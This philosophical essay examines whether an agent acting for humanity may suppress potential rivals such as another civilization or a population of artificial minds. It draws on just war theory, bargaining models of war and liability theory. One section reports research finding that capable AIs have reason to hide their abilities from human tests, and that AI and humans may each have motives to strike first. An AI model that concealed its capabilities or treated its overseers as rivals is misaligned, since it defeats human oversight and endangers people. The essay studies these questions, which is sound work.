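# Preventive suppression of potential future rivals to humanity

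## The question, the terms and a test case

Potential rivals are beings that pose no threat now but might later become able and willing to do humanity grave harm. They could be another civilization, a population of artificial minds, or descendants of humans who have changed so much that they no longer share humanity's aims. Preventive suppression means actively interfering with a potential rival by destroying it, disabling it or holding down its development. Declining aid is much milder, and means withholding help that the rival had no prior claim to and that would have sped its development. The question is whether an agent acting for humanity may suppress a potential rival, and whether declining to help one requires any comparable justification.

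Lawyers and philosophers have long asked this about states. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius allowed a state to attack first if it was morally certain that an enemy would attack, but not if it merely feared an attack. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, counts him among several major writers who left room for such wars. Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state must wait until an adversary has deliberately done something that calls for a response. Writers on self-defence ask a related question, which is when one person may harm another to avert a danger. Both groups wrote about governments and individuals, not humanity as a whole, but most of their concepts carry over.

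The question of how to treat potential rivals is hardest for an agent that has a side. An agent that cared nothing for outsiders would face only a tactical question. A perfectly neutral agent would face a moral one, but it would give a human being and a member of the other civilization equal weight and look for the course that was best for everyone. An advanced AI built to serve humanity would have a side (proposals differ over whose good an AI should serve), and so would a future world government. Such an agent's task is to protect humans in particular, perhaps for centuries, which gives it a reason to look for dangers while they are still small. But it may also owe something to beings it does not serve. National governments already face this tension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* takes the view that a people deciding whether to fight may somewhat favor its own citizens'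 political interests, but must still justify every harm it does to foreigners.

### Defence, pre-emption and prevention

Defence, in the plain sense, is force that repels an attack already under way. Pre-emption is force used to stop an imminent attack. Prevention is force used to stop a feared attack that is not imminent. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* draws these distinctions, and Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) defines preventive force in nearly the same words.

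Soviet resistance to the German invasion of 1941 was defence. The usual example of pre-emption is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt put its forces on maximum alert, massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that if war came Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Israel struck first, on June 5. The standard example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, for fear that Iraq would one day use nuclear weapons against it. As McMahan points out, Israel did not fear a particular attack at a particular time. But if Israel was going to bomb the reactor, it had to do so before the reactor started running, because a later strike would have released radioactive material on a catastrophic scale.

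Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the 1967 war, and that Nasser would probably have been content to keep the Straits shut and his army on the border. But Israel could not wait indefinitely, because it relied on reservists whom it could not keep mobilized for long. Walzer still defends the Israeli strike, so he draws the moral line at "sufficient threat" rather than imminent attack.

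In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee suspects that imminence, or closeness in time, is a proxy for something else. He borrows from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein the idea of an "incipient" attack, one to which the opponent has already committed itself in a seemingly irrevocable way. A state that strikes at that point is intercepting an attack, while a state that strikes earlier is only anticipating one.

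Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, proposes calling force pre-emptive when the feared wrong is highly certain and preventive when it is not. He imagines a state whose intelligence shows either a 5% chance that its neighbour will attack in three days or a 95% chance that it will attack in ten years. In both cases the state can repel the attack only by striking at once. A test of imminence, Vergara argues, would permit force against the unlikely attack and forbid it against the likely one, which seems backwards. The first case is a weaker objection than he supposes, because the usual theory also requires that a war be proportionate, and a 5% chance of attack counts for little in judging proportionality. His redefinition also combines time and probability in one word, so whether a distant but likely attack justifies force can no longer be posed as a question about prevention.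 It is clearer to define the terms by time and treat probability separately.

The choice of word has had political consequences. In September 2002 the United States government announced that it would act "preemptively" against threats whose time and place were uncertain. McMahan reads this as a claim to a right of prevention under a less contentious name. Lawyers dispute whether even pre-emption is legal, because the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan considers it settled that preventive war is illegal, while Dipert thinks this is open to debate.

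Threats also differ in what the other party has and intends. For Walzer, a threat is sufficient when there is a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A capacity to threaten is less than this. A well-armed state on good terms with its neighbours has the means to do great harm but no intent to use them. Iraq in 1981 was the reverse, since it was officially at war with Israel but did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Where there is only a possibility of threatening, the other party has neither the means nor the intent yet, though it might develop both. Walzer looks for enemies already engaged in doing harm and sets aside "possible or potential enemies". A potential rival of humanity is at most a potential enemy.

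How serious a threat is and how well anyone can know about it are also separate questions. Dipert complains that most writers on war have discussed which facts would justify an attack but neglected how strong the evidence for those facts must be.

### Liability, necessity, proportionality and partiality

A person is liable to a harm if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to suffer it in a given way and for a given purpose. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man is trying to kill someone out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The victim may throw it, and because the attacker is liable to this harm, he cannot justly complain, claim compensation or fight back.

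Those who are not liable to attack are innocent, in the sense that they have done nothing to lose their right against it. McMahan sets out this sense in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*. His *The Ethics of Killing in War* cites Thomas Nagel's observation that "innocent" had an older meaning in the just war tradition, "currently harmless". A potential rival is currently harmless by definition. It is less clear whether it must also be innocent in the newer sense, because philosophers disagree about whether beings that have attacked no one can be liable to attack.

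Some harms to the innocent may still be permissible. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, many think a bystander may turn it onto a side-track where it will kill one. The justification for turning it is called a lesser-evil justification. The person who dies keeps the right not to be killed, so the bystander wrongs him. The good achieved must therefore be far greater than the harm done, and many hold that the bystander owes compensation.

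Necessity is the condition that no less harmful means would avert the threat well enough, so it depends partly on how likely each means is to work. Suppose that killing an attacker gives a 90% chance of survival and breaking his arm gives 10%. Killing is then plausibly necessary, even though breaking his arm might have worked. If breaking his arm gave a 70% chance, it would be doubtful that killing was necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

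Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted, discounted by its probability. If someone can avoid a slap only by killing the assailant, the killing meets the necessity condition but is disproportionate, so they must accept the slap. To judge necessity, we compare an action with every other way of dealing with the threat, whereas to judge proportionality, we compare it with doing nothing. The proportionality standard is far stricter for harm to the innocent than for harm to people who are liable to it.

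Permitted partiality is the moral permission to give one's own interests, or those of the people one serves, more weight than an impartial view would. Philosophers first used it to explain why nobody has to ruin themselves to help strangers. Some now extend it to harming others, which would allow a person to save their own life by killing someone who threatens it through no fault of their own. Critics reply that it is hard to extend the permission this far without also allowing people to kill bystanders.

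### The Neighbour case

An agent that acts for humanity finds another civilization, the Neighbour, which has ten billion persons, the same number as humanity. The Neighbour is less advanced than humanity but growing faster. It has no hostile plan and does not know that humanity exists. The agent estimates a 5% chance that within 200 years the Neighbour will be both able and willing to destroy humanity.

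A civilization that is able and willing to attack might still never do so, so the chance of the Neighbour destroying humanity in those two centuries is at most 5%. At humanity's present size, the expected loss is at most 500 million lives, not counting the generations that would never be born. The 5% figure is the agent's own estimate and could be wrong.

An attack on the Neighbour would count as prevention under any of the definitions above. It meets McMahan's because the danger is distant, and Vergara's because the danger is improbable. The danger is also much weaker than in Dipert's analogy, where a belligerent neighbour has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again and has just taken delivery of a mortar or a rocket launcher, and no police will come to help. Dipert thinks you may strike first in that situation if your evidence is strong enough. The Neighbour has not attacked,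 sworn to attack or acquired a weapon.

Invented cases like this one let a reader hold most facts fixed and change one at a time. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war advises less confidence in moral intuitions the further a case is from lived experience, and few cases are further from it than meeting an unknown civilization. A first reaction to the Neighbour case is therefore a starting point and cannot settle much by itself.

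The agent has eight options, listed roughly from the most to the least intrusive:

1. Destroy the Neighbour.
2. Disable its industry, leaving most of its people alive at first but without much of what sustains them.
3. Hold it permanently below a technological ceiling, for instance by sabotaging every line of research that would carry it past a fixed level.
4. Occupy the resources it would need in order to grow, such as uninhabited planets nearby, without touching the territory it lives on.
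5. Stop others from helping it.
6. Withdraw help that humanity is already giving it.
7. Decline to give it help.
8. Trade and make treaties with it.

Options 1 to 4 are suppression. Option 7 is declining aid, and option 8 interferes with nobody. The remaining two are harder to classify. An agent that stops others from helping interferes with third parties who were willing to help, and an agent that withdraws help takes away something the Neighbour may have come to depend on. How to classify these two options depends partly on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

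Two of the options also need extra facts. The Neighbour does not know of humanity, so any help it now receives must be covert. For example, the agent might have been deflecting asteroids from its path. Trade and treaties require the agent to reveal that humanity exists, and the Neighbour can then form intentions towards humanity that it could not have formed before.

In the first of two variants, the Neighbour is a population of ten billion artificial minds on Earth. The 5% estimate is unchanged and the minds still have no hostile plan, but they know that humans exist. Humans may have made them and may own the machines they run on. Disabling their industry could then mean switching off the power that keeps them running. That electricity might count as help that humans are free to withdraw, or as something the minds are by now entitled to.

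In the second variant, the Neighbour does not exist yet. The agent foresees that it will arise unless someone intervenes, perhaps from a planned settlement of altered humans or from a design for artificial minds that nobody has run. Since there is no one to attack, disable or contain, suppression means preventing the Neighbour from coming into existence rather than destroying it.

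## Why a rising rival gives a reason to strike early

An agent that finds the Neighbour while it is still weak has an obvious argument for attacking. If the two civilizations are going to fight, humanity should fight while it can win. That premise is doubtful because war destroys lives and goods that the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer some settlement to fighting, whether now or in 200 years. Political scientists have worked out when such a settlement exists and when a change in relative strength puts it out of reach. Their theory provides the best purely self-interested case for an early attack, and it also suggests what could remove the motive.

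### Why some deal normally beats war

Wars recur even though they harm everyone who fights them, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, which they could avoid by agreeing to the outcome they expect without fighting. To explain a war between rational opponents, one must therefore show what stopped them from making a deal, as well as what each had to gain.

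Suppose two people dispute $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight would.

Suppose sides A and B could fight over a prize worth 1. A would win with probability p, and war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it always exists because both costs are positive. The range rises and falls with p, so a side with better odds can expect better terms without fighting.

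The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither may prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. And the sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough to find a share within the range. Fearon thinks few prizes are truly indivisible, since the parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. The prize can be divided even when survival is at stake, because two civilizations that both want to survive only have to divide space, energy and weapons, which come in any quantity.

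Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational opponents might still fail to find a deal. One is that they have private information and a motive to mislead each other about it. If each of the two people were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Just before the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but could not convince the Russians, who had no reason to believe mere announcements. Explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

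The other reason is a commitment problem, the kind a rising rival creates. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

### How a power shift removes the deal

Historians have often explained preventive wars as attacks by a declining power that feared being attacked later. Fearon replies that a change in relative power alone cannot explain a war. The rising side does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. The declining side need not expect a war later, since a deal will be available then too, but it does have reason to fear the terms of that deal.

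A small example shows how this can lead to war. Humanity and a rival divide a pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A war destroys 20% of each pot still to be divided, and the winner keeps the rest, so winning a war now is worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Humanity has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later. A war now is therefore worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to humanity and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 to the rival.

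To avoid war, the rival must offer humanity at least 1.28 over the two periods. The most it can offer now is the whole pot, worth 1. Later, humanity would probably lose a war and could expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from fighting, so a rival that can dictate terms will concede no more than that. Peace is then worth at most 1.16 to humanity, so humanity does better by attacking now, even if the rival offers the whole pot.

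The rival would gladly promise more. If it could bind itself to leave humanity 0.28 later, humanity would get 1.28 from peace, the same as it expects from war, and the rival would get 0.72 instead of 0.32. Any binding promise between 0.28 and 0.68 makes both better off than war. But without something to enforce it, humanity can't rely on the promise. When the time comes, the rival would get 0.72 by keeping a promise of 0.28 and 0.84 by breaking it. Humanity attacks because it can foresee that the rival would break its promise.

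| Outcome | Humanity | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 1.16 | at least 0.84 | 2.00 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.28 later | 1.28 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.50 later | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The conclusion depends on how far humanity's chance of winning falls and how much war destroys. If that chance later fell only to 35%, the rival would have to concede 0.28 then even if it had promised nothing, and humanity would have nothing to gain from attacking. If war destroyed more than about 29% of the pot, humanity would prefer even the bad peace.

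Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes the point to any two parties who divide a stream of benefits over time, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each lock in a share by force, though using force destroys some of the benefits. Peaceful bargaining must break down if the rising side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest case, the rising side's chance of winning jumps once, by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits. Very patient parties will then fight if Δ(1 − d) > d. With the numbers above, Δ(1 − d) is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, well over d, which is 0.2.

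The two-period example gives humanity a reason to attack only if the rival dictates the later terms. Under Powell's looser limit on promises, a stronger rival can credibly leave humanity whatever the rival could not win by fighting. A later war would be worth 0.64 to the rival, so the rival might leave humanity as much as 0.36. Peace would then be worth up to 1.36 to humanity, which would have no reason to attack. But humanity has a reason again if a third period is added and its odds stay at 20%. War now is then worth 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.72. An agent that plans for centuries faces a game with many more periods, so a good settlement in the first one makes up less of the total.

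Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its opponent forever, but it must pay for deterrence every year, and fighting one war may look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An agent that had to guard humanity against the Neighbour for 200 years could reason the same way.

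This case is weaker against the Neighbour itself, because the example treats betrayal as certain, whereas the agent puts the chance that the Neighbour will become able and willing to destroy humanity at 5%. If there were a 5% chance that the Neighbour would break its promise and leave humanity nothing, a promise of 0.30 would still make peace worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 1.285, slightly more than war. A risk this small barely raises the amount the Neighbour must promise for peace to be better.

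A share of a pot is also a poor measure of extinction, so an agent concerned above all with survival would compare risks of destruction instead. In the example, humanity loses one war in five. If losing meant destruction, attacking would carry a 20% risk, four times the 5% risk of waiting. Humanity's real odds of winning may be far better than 80%, because the Neighbour is less advanced and suspects nothing. But an attack reduces the danger only if the chance that it ends in humanity's destruction is below 5%. That chance includes the risk that survivors rebuild, and they would have a motive for revenge that the Neighbour now lacks.

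### Humans and artificial minds

The first variant of the Neighbour case replaces the distant civilization with ten billion artificial minds on Earth, and others have already applied the theory to this kind of conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially serious between humans and AIs. He assumes that the AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power, and that both sides act rationally. The AIs don't need a government, because a civil war requires only enough coordination to fight.

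Power shifts are Goldstein's clearest case. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, have sometimes gained abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves. Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued in 1987 that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger's growth is limited and it is unlikely to overtake the leading power. In 2011 Levy added that speed also matters, because leaders treat a fast rise as a sign of how far the challenger will eventually pull ahead, and because it leaves them less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. AI looks likely to rise further and faster than most human challengers, which would strengthen the motive for preventive war.

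Some deals that humans and AIs might want would themselves shift power. Letting AIs improve themselves would make them stronger, for example, and an off-switch would make them weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission would shift power somewhat. A later result of Fearon's, reported in Powell's article, gives a little more hope. Fearon found that parties disputing territory that confers military strength never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power. But the side making the concessions fares badly, because each new demand leaves it just short of preferring war.

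Information failures are also likely. Multiple-choice test scores are poor evidence of who would win a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Nobody knows how weapons designed for one kind of body would work against the other. Ignorance alone does not produce war, since both sides might be equally unsure, but Goldstein gives reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about who would win. Humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently, each may bluff, and people who think of AIs as tools may never consider that humans could lose.

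His remaining worry is how far a war would go once it started. Enemies often limit a war without negotiating by settling on a conspicuous line, such as a river, a coast, or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. They work best when both sides have the same things to lose, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or prisoners, and their data centres may be inside human cities. This is a reason to doubt that the agent could disable the artificial minds' industry (option 2) and stop there.

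Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that humans and a misaligned AI might each have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. They are less sure that one state would attack another to stop its AI programme. States can have a motive for preventive war for a long time without acting on it, and in this case leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not work, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons.

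Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. Mohseni (2026) considers such AIs in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, and examines whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they could hurt it. If it would lose 30% of its output without human help, and humans could destroy another 10% in a conflict, it will give them less than 40% of the resources. Once it needs nothing from humans and they can barely hurt it, it will give them next to nothing. Humans can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed, even if the two sides never fight.

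That prospect gives humans a reason to stop the AI's advance while they can. Mohseni models this decision in two periods. After the first, humans may halt the AI's development, which preserves the current agreement. If development continues, the two sides make a new agreement that reflects the AI's new position. Humans halt whenever the new agreement would give them less than the old one. Greater independence for the AI, a stronger bargaining position, or a greater ability to harm humans in a conflict can only strengthen the reason to halt.

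Some of these halts are wasteful, because a more capable AI could have produced enough to leave at least one side better off and neither worse off. If the AI can commit in the first period to giving humans a share in the second, humans halt only when no later division would improve on stopping. The binding promise in the worked example prevents war in the same way.

Humans would also have no reason to halt if the AI cared enough about them, even without a promise. But in a computed example, Mohseni found that moderate care made wasteful halts more common, because it improved the first agreement and so gave humans more to lose. The problem went away only when the AI gave human welfare nearly all the weight in its decisions.

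Much of this rests on premises that Mohseni states but does not derive. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need humans less, bargain harder, and have less to fear from them relative to what it can produce. New tasks for humans might instead keep AI dependent on them. Mohseni also treats all AIs as one party in most of the results, and the commitment result depends on humans being able to halt development and to tell what the next agreement would bring.

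A halt is also much milder than a war. If humans only stop building more capable systems, nothing is destroyed, and the halt resembles declining aid (option 7). A halt that prevents existing minds from developing themselves is option 3, a permanent ceiling on a population that has attacked nobody. Mohseni's model does not distinguish between these two kinds of halt, but we have to when we assess them morally.

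### What could remove the motive

Even if a rising rival gives a real reason to attack, the attack is unnecessary if a milder measure would be enough. The worked example can be used to test alternatives, because each alternative has to change one of the example's numbers.

Monitoring addresses disagreement about strength, and Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into how AI systems work internally. But in the worked example, both sides have perfect information and still go to war. Knowing more can even make war more likely. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain went to war once it was confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Monitoring also gives AIs a reason to hide their abilities. If humans halt any AI they find to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to appear weaker, even if it wishes humans well. Mohseni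 shows that when such AIs are not too common and concealment is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities. Humans then learn nothing from the tests, and concealment is not evidence of bad intent. Monitoring is more useful for checking that a rival is keeping an agreement.

Caps on growth limit the power shift directly. Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. In the worked example, a cap that kept humanity's later chance of winning at 35% or more would be enough. Developers can limit the systems they build, and two parties can agree to limits on both, but a cap that humanity imposes on the Neighbour by sabotage is itself suppression, not a peaceful alternative to it. Attempts at control may also provoke resistance. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that efforts to keep an advanced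 AI under control could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Humanity can also improve its later odds without interfering with anyone else, by growing faster itself or building better defences. Writers on AI say little about this option, but it may be the most natural one against a distant civilization.

The more two sides produce together through trade, the more a war between them destroys. In the example, humanity stops wanting war once the loss passes about 29%. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI that can own what it earns and enforce a bargain in court has something to lose from conflict, and humans and AIs can then benefit from trading repeatedly.

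Mohseni objects that trade protects humans only while AI needs what they sell. Legal rights keep an AI trading as long as trade is worth more to it than breaking the arrangement, and the value of trade falls to zero as the AI stops needing human work. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AIs, which they write "may simply not need anything from humans". Binding laws don't solve this problem, because someone has to enforce them, and if the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them.

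Matthew Barnett replied to this kind of worry in *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024). By Mohseni's account, he argues that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them, and that people who want only a comfortable life are easy to satisfy. Mohseni accepts that humans lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs. But an AI could do damage without being hostile. It might outbid humans for land, energy and materials, and it would keep doing so if no amount of resources were enough for it. People may also want to keep the power to correct an AI, which is harder to grant than comfort.

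The disagreement depends on whether the stronger side would want what the weaker side has. Mohseni's worry is more pressing for the artificial minds on Earth, because they use the same electricity and land as humans. Barnett's reply fits the original Neighbour better, since the Neighbour lives far away and has so far managed without anything of humanity's. It and humanity may therefore have little to fight about for a long time.

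The most direct remedy is a promise that the rising side cannot break, or would lose by breaking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines such promises in a problem with the same structure, where the United States is the rising side. It examines how the United States, if advanced AI were about to give it overwhelming power, could persuade other states that it would not threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first.

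Expensive gestures do not help much. An aggressive state that expects to dominate later will spend as much as a peaceful one to avoid a war in the meantime, so other states can't infer its intentions from its spending. The penalty has to fall on the state only if it breaks its word. One way is to place valuable assets with a third party, which can destroy them if that happens. The United States could, for instance, house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. In the worked example, the rival gains 0.12 by breaking a promise of 0.28, so it would lose more than it gained if it had deposited assets worth more than 0.12. More speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that automatically disable a state's key assets if it strikes first.

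Each of these reassurances has to survive the power shift that makes it necessary. The rising side may grow so rich that a deposit that is huge today becomes trivial, or so strong that it can take the deposit back by force. It might build new weapons without the built-in limits. Its leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once they hold so much power. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard when others are certain that a state will dominate and wants to use its dominance. It is more feasible when they are unsure, because a modest gain in trust may then be enough to prevent an attack. The Neighbour case is more hopeful in this respect, because the agent already thinks hostility is improbable.

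Mohseni points out that the terms of a commitment device are themselves a bargain and reflect each side's strength at the time, so humans should seek such devices while they still have leverage. Humanity could therefore get the best terms during the same years in which it could win a war against a rising rival. An agent that uses those years to prepare an attack gives up its best chance of a settlement.

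None of these agreements can begin until the Neighbour knows that humanity exists. An agent that attacks without making contact cannot claim that a deal was impossible, because it never tried to make one. It could answer that contact is dangerous, because the Neighbour might turn hostile on learning of humanity and each side might then fear that the other will strike first. That answer has some force, but the agent would have to estimate how much contact would raise the 5% risk, and how much a treaty, better defences or faster growth would lower it. Without these estimates, the agent has shown only that attacking is one way to reduce the danger.

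### A reason to strike and a right to strike

Even if every alternative failed and humanity would do better by attacking, the bargaining model would explain why a rational agent attacks without showing that the attack is morally permissible. Fearon and Powell set out to explain wars, and in their models a party's share depends on what it could take by force, whether or not that share is just.

In the worked example, the two periods together provide 2 to divide, so an equal share would be 1. A rival that surrenders the whole first pot and then concedes 0.16 gives humanity 1.16, which is more than half. Humanity still attacks, because war is worth 1.28, so it is not defending anything it could claim as its fair share. A robber who is stronger than his victim today but expects to be weaker tomorrow has the same reason to attack.

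The example also counts the rival's outcome only as a limit on the deals it will accept. War cuts the rival's expected share from at least 0.84 to 0.32, but humanity's calculation does not include this loss. In a real war the rival would lose lives, and if its members are innocent, the agent must count those lives under the strictest standard of proportionality.

Fear may be a better reason to attack than greed, and humanity's fear of destruction is more serious than a quarrel over shares. But a commitment problem can arise without any misconduct. The rival in the example would benefit from binding itself, and it can't do so because there is nobody to enforce its promise. The Neighbour has not even refused to give a guarantee, since nobody has asked for one. If the agent has a right to attack, that right must come from something other than the Neighbour's growing strength and its inability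 to promise how it will use that strength.

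## Whether beings that have attacked no one can be liable to attack

The most obvious source of a right to attack the Neighbour would be something its members had done to make themselves liable. The main objection to preventive attack is that a potential rival has done nothing of the kind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intentional attack on someone is just only if that person is liable to it.
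2. People become liable only through something they have done.
3. The members of a merely potential rival have done nothing that could make them liable.
4. An intentional attack on them is therefore unjust.

The argument determines only whether the agent must meet the stricter standard for harming the innocent, not whether the agent may attack, since an unjust attack might still be permissible as a lesser evil. Writers disagree mostly about the second and third premises, specifically over what counts as doing something and how early in the path to an attack it begins to count.

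### A neighbour's growing power

Early modern writers on war asked whether a state could attack a neighbour simply because the neighbour was getting stronger. Panizza (2005), in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*, distinguishes theologians, who saw war as a way of carrying out justice, from humanist lawyers, who saw it as something closer to a duel.

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria taught in *The Second Relectio*, his 1539 lecture on the law of war, that the only just cause for war is a wrong already done, and that not every wrong is serious enough. His reason, which McMahan quotes, was that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects, and may not use the sword on subjects who have done no wrong. Vitoria also considered whether soldiers may kill innocent people who might be dangerous later, such as enemy children who will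 grow up to fight. He allowed that someone might defend the killing but thought it wrong, because nobody should die for an offence they have not yet committed, and captivity and exile were available instead.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, was much more permissive. According to Classics of Strategy's *Alberico Gentili, De Jure Belli Libri Tres*, he thought only a fool waits to be struck, and he approved of defence even against dangers that are "not meditated, but are probable and possible". But he required a just fear, meaning fear of a greater evil that even a very brave person might feel. This standard does not make growing power alone a ground for war. Some scholars think he wanted other states to act early against Spain, which was already expanding.

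Francis Bacon came closer to treating a rival's growth as sufficient grounds for war. In his essay *Of Empire* he rejected the theologians' view that a just war requires a previous injury, and held that "a just fear of an imminent danger, though there be no blow given" is enough. "Imminent" suggests pre-emption, but just before this passage Bacon praises three kings who were ready to fight whenever one of them gained territory, so he seems to have had the balance of power in mind too.

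Grotius denies that dread of a neighbour's increasing strength justifies war, in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*. He requires moral certainty about both the neighbour's forces and its intention to attack. The section headings in his *De iure belli ac pacis* are stricter, allowing defence only against an aggressor and only when the danger is present and certain.

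Grotius may permit less prevention than Dipert supposes. McMahan's *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007) cites a passage in which Grotius lets a state forestall distant violence only indirectly, by punishing a crime already begun. On that reading, a state already fighting an aggressor may go on to disarm it, but may not start a war to do so. The Neighbour meets neither test, since it has begun no crime and a 5% estimate is far from moral certainty.

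Dipert finds stronger support for preventive war in the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel. But even Vattel, as Walzer describes him, looked for earlier signs of greed and ambition, and a refusal to give guarantees, as well as an increase in power. Nobody has asked the Neighbour for such guarantees. Of these writers, only Gentili left a formula loose enough to cover the Neighbour, and only if a 5% chance makes a danger "probable and possible".

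Walzer objects to preventive war because of the people it kills. Unlike soldiers in an invading army, who are instruments of an aggressive intention, soldiers who may one day be dangerous are still engaged in "entirely legitimate" activities, and anyone who attacks them will always face the charge of having attacked people who were doing nothing wrong. He also says that boasts and insults do not amount to a threat, and neither does an ordinary arms race unless someone breaks an agreed limit. The Neighbour has not even boasted, insulted anyone or joined an arms race.

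### How McMahan finds liability before an attack

McMahan instead starts from the claim that all defence is preventive in one sense, because nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. An attack in progress is strong evidence that more harm will follow, but not proof, because the attacker might repent or collapse in pain from a kidney stone. Like Vergara, McMahan concludes that a distant attack can be more certain than a nearer one.

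In McMahan's Paralysis case, an illness will temporarily paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to a confederate and find the details in his diary. The police don't help, because your enemy, a former psychiatrist, convinces them that you are delusional. You can't flee, because only one hospital has the equipment to keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that is the only way to survive.

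In the Future Killer case, doctors discover a rare combination of genes that gives people a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. A five-year-old boy has these genes. He torments animals and bullies other children, but he has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to lock him up for life, as a kind of quarantine. McMahan accepts that this may be permissible but thinks it would wrong the boy, and that society would owe him as normal and happy a life as possible, which nobody would owe the enemy in the Paralysis case.

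The boy is at least as predictable as the enemy, so a high probability of attacking cannot by itself make someone liable. McMahan finds the same idea in our attitude to punishment. Even if the only purpose of prison were to prevent future crimes, we could still insist on imprisoning only people who have already committed one.

The traditional theory of just war can't explain why the enemy would be liable to attack and the boy would not, because it makes people liable only when they actively pose a threat, and the enemy does not yet pose one. It therefore rules out preventive war by definition, since nobody would be a legitimate target. McMahan rejects this test. He thinks people are liable when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, which they can be before they pose one in the traditional sense. He describes three kinds of case in which this is so.

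In the clearest kind of case, a person has already committed an offence that raises the risk of an attack. McMahan imagines a violently jealous husband who is holding his wife captive at home and will leave in two days for a year of military service overseas. He has not yet attacked her, but he is drunk and increasingly menacing, and she reasonably believes that her life is in serious danger. McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep. Killing him just to end two days of captivity would be disproportionate, but the captivity makes him liable to defensive force, and the danger to her life then counts in deciding how much force is proportionate.

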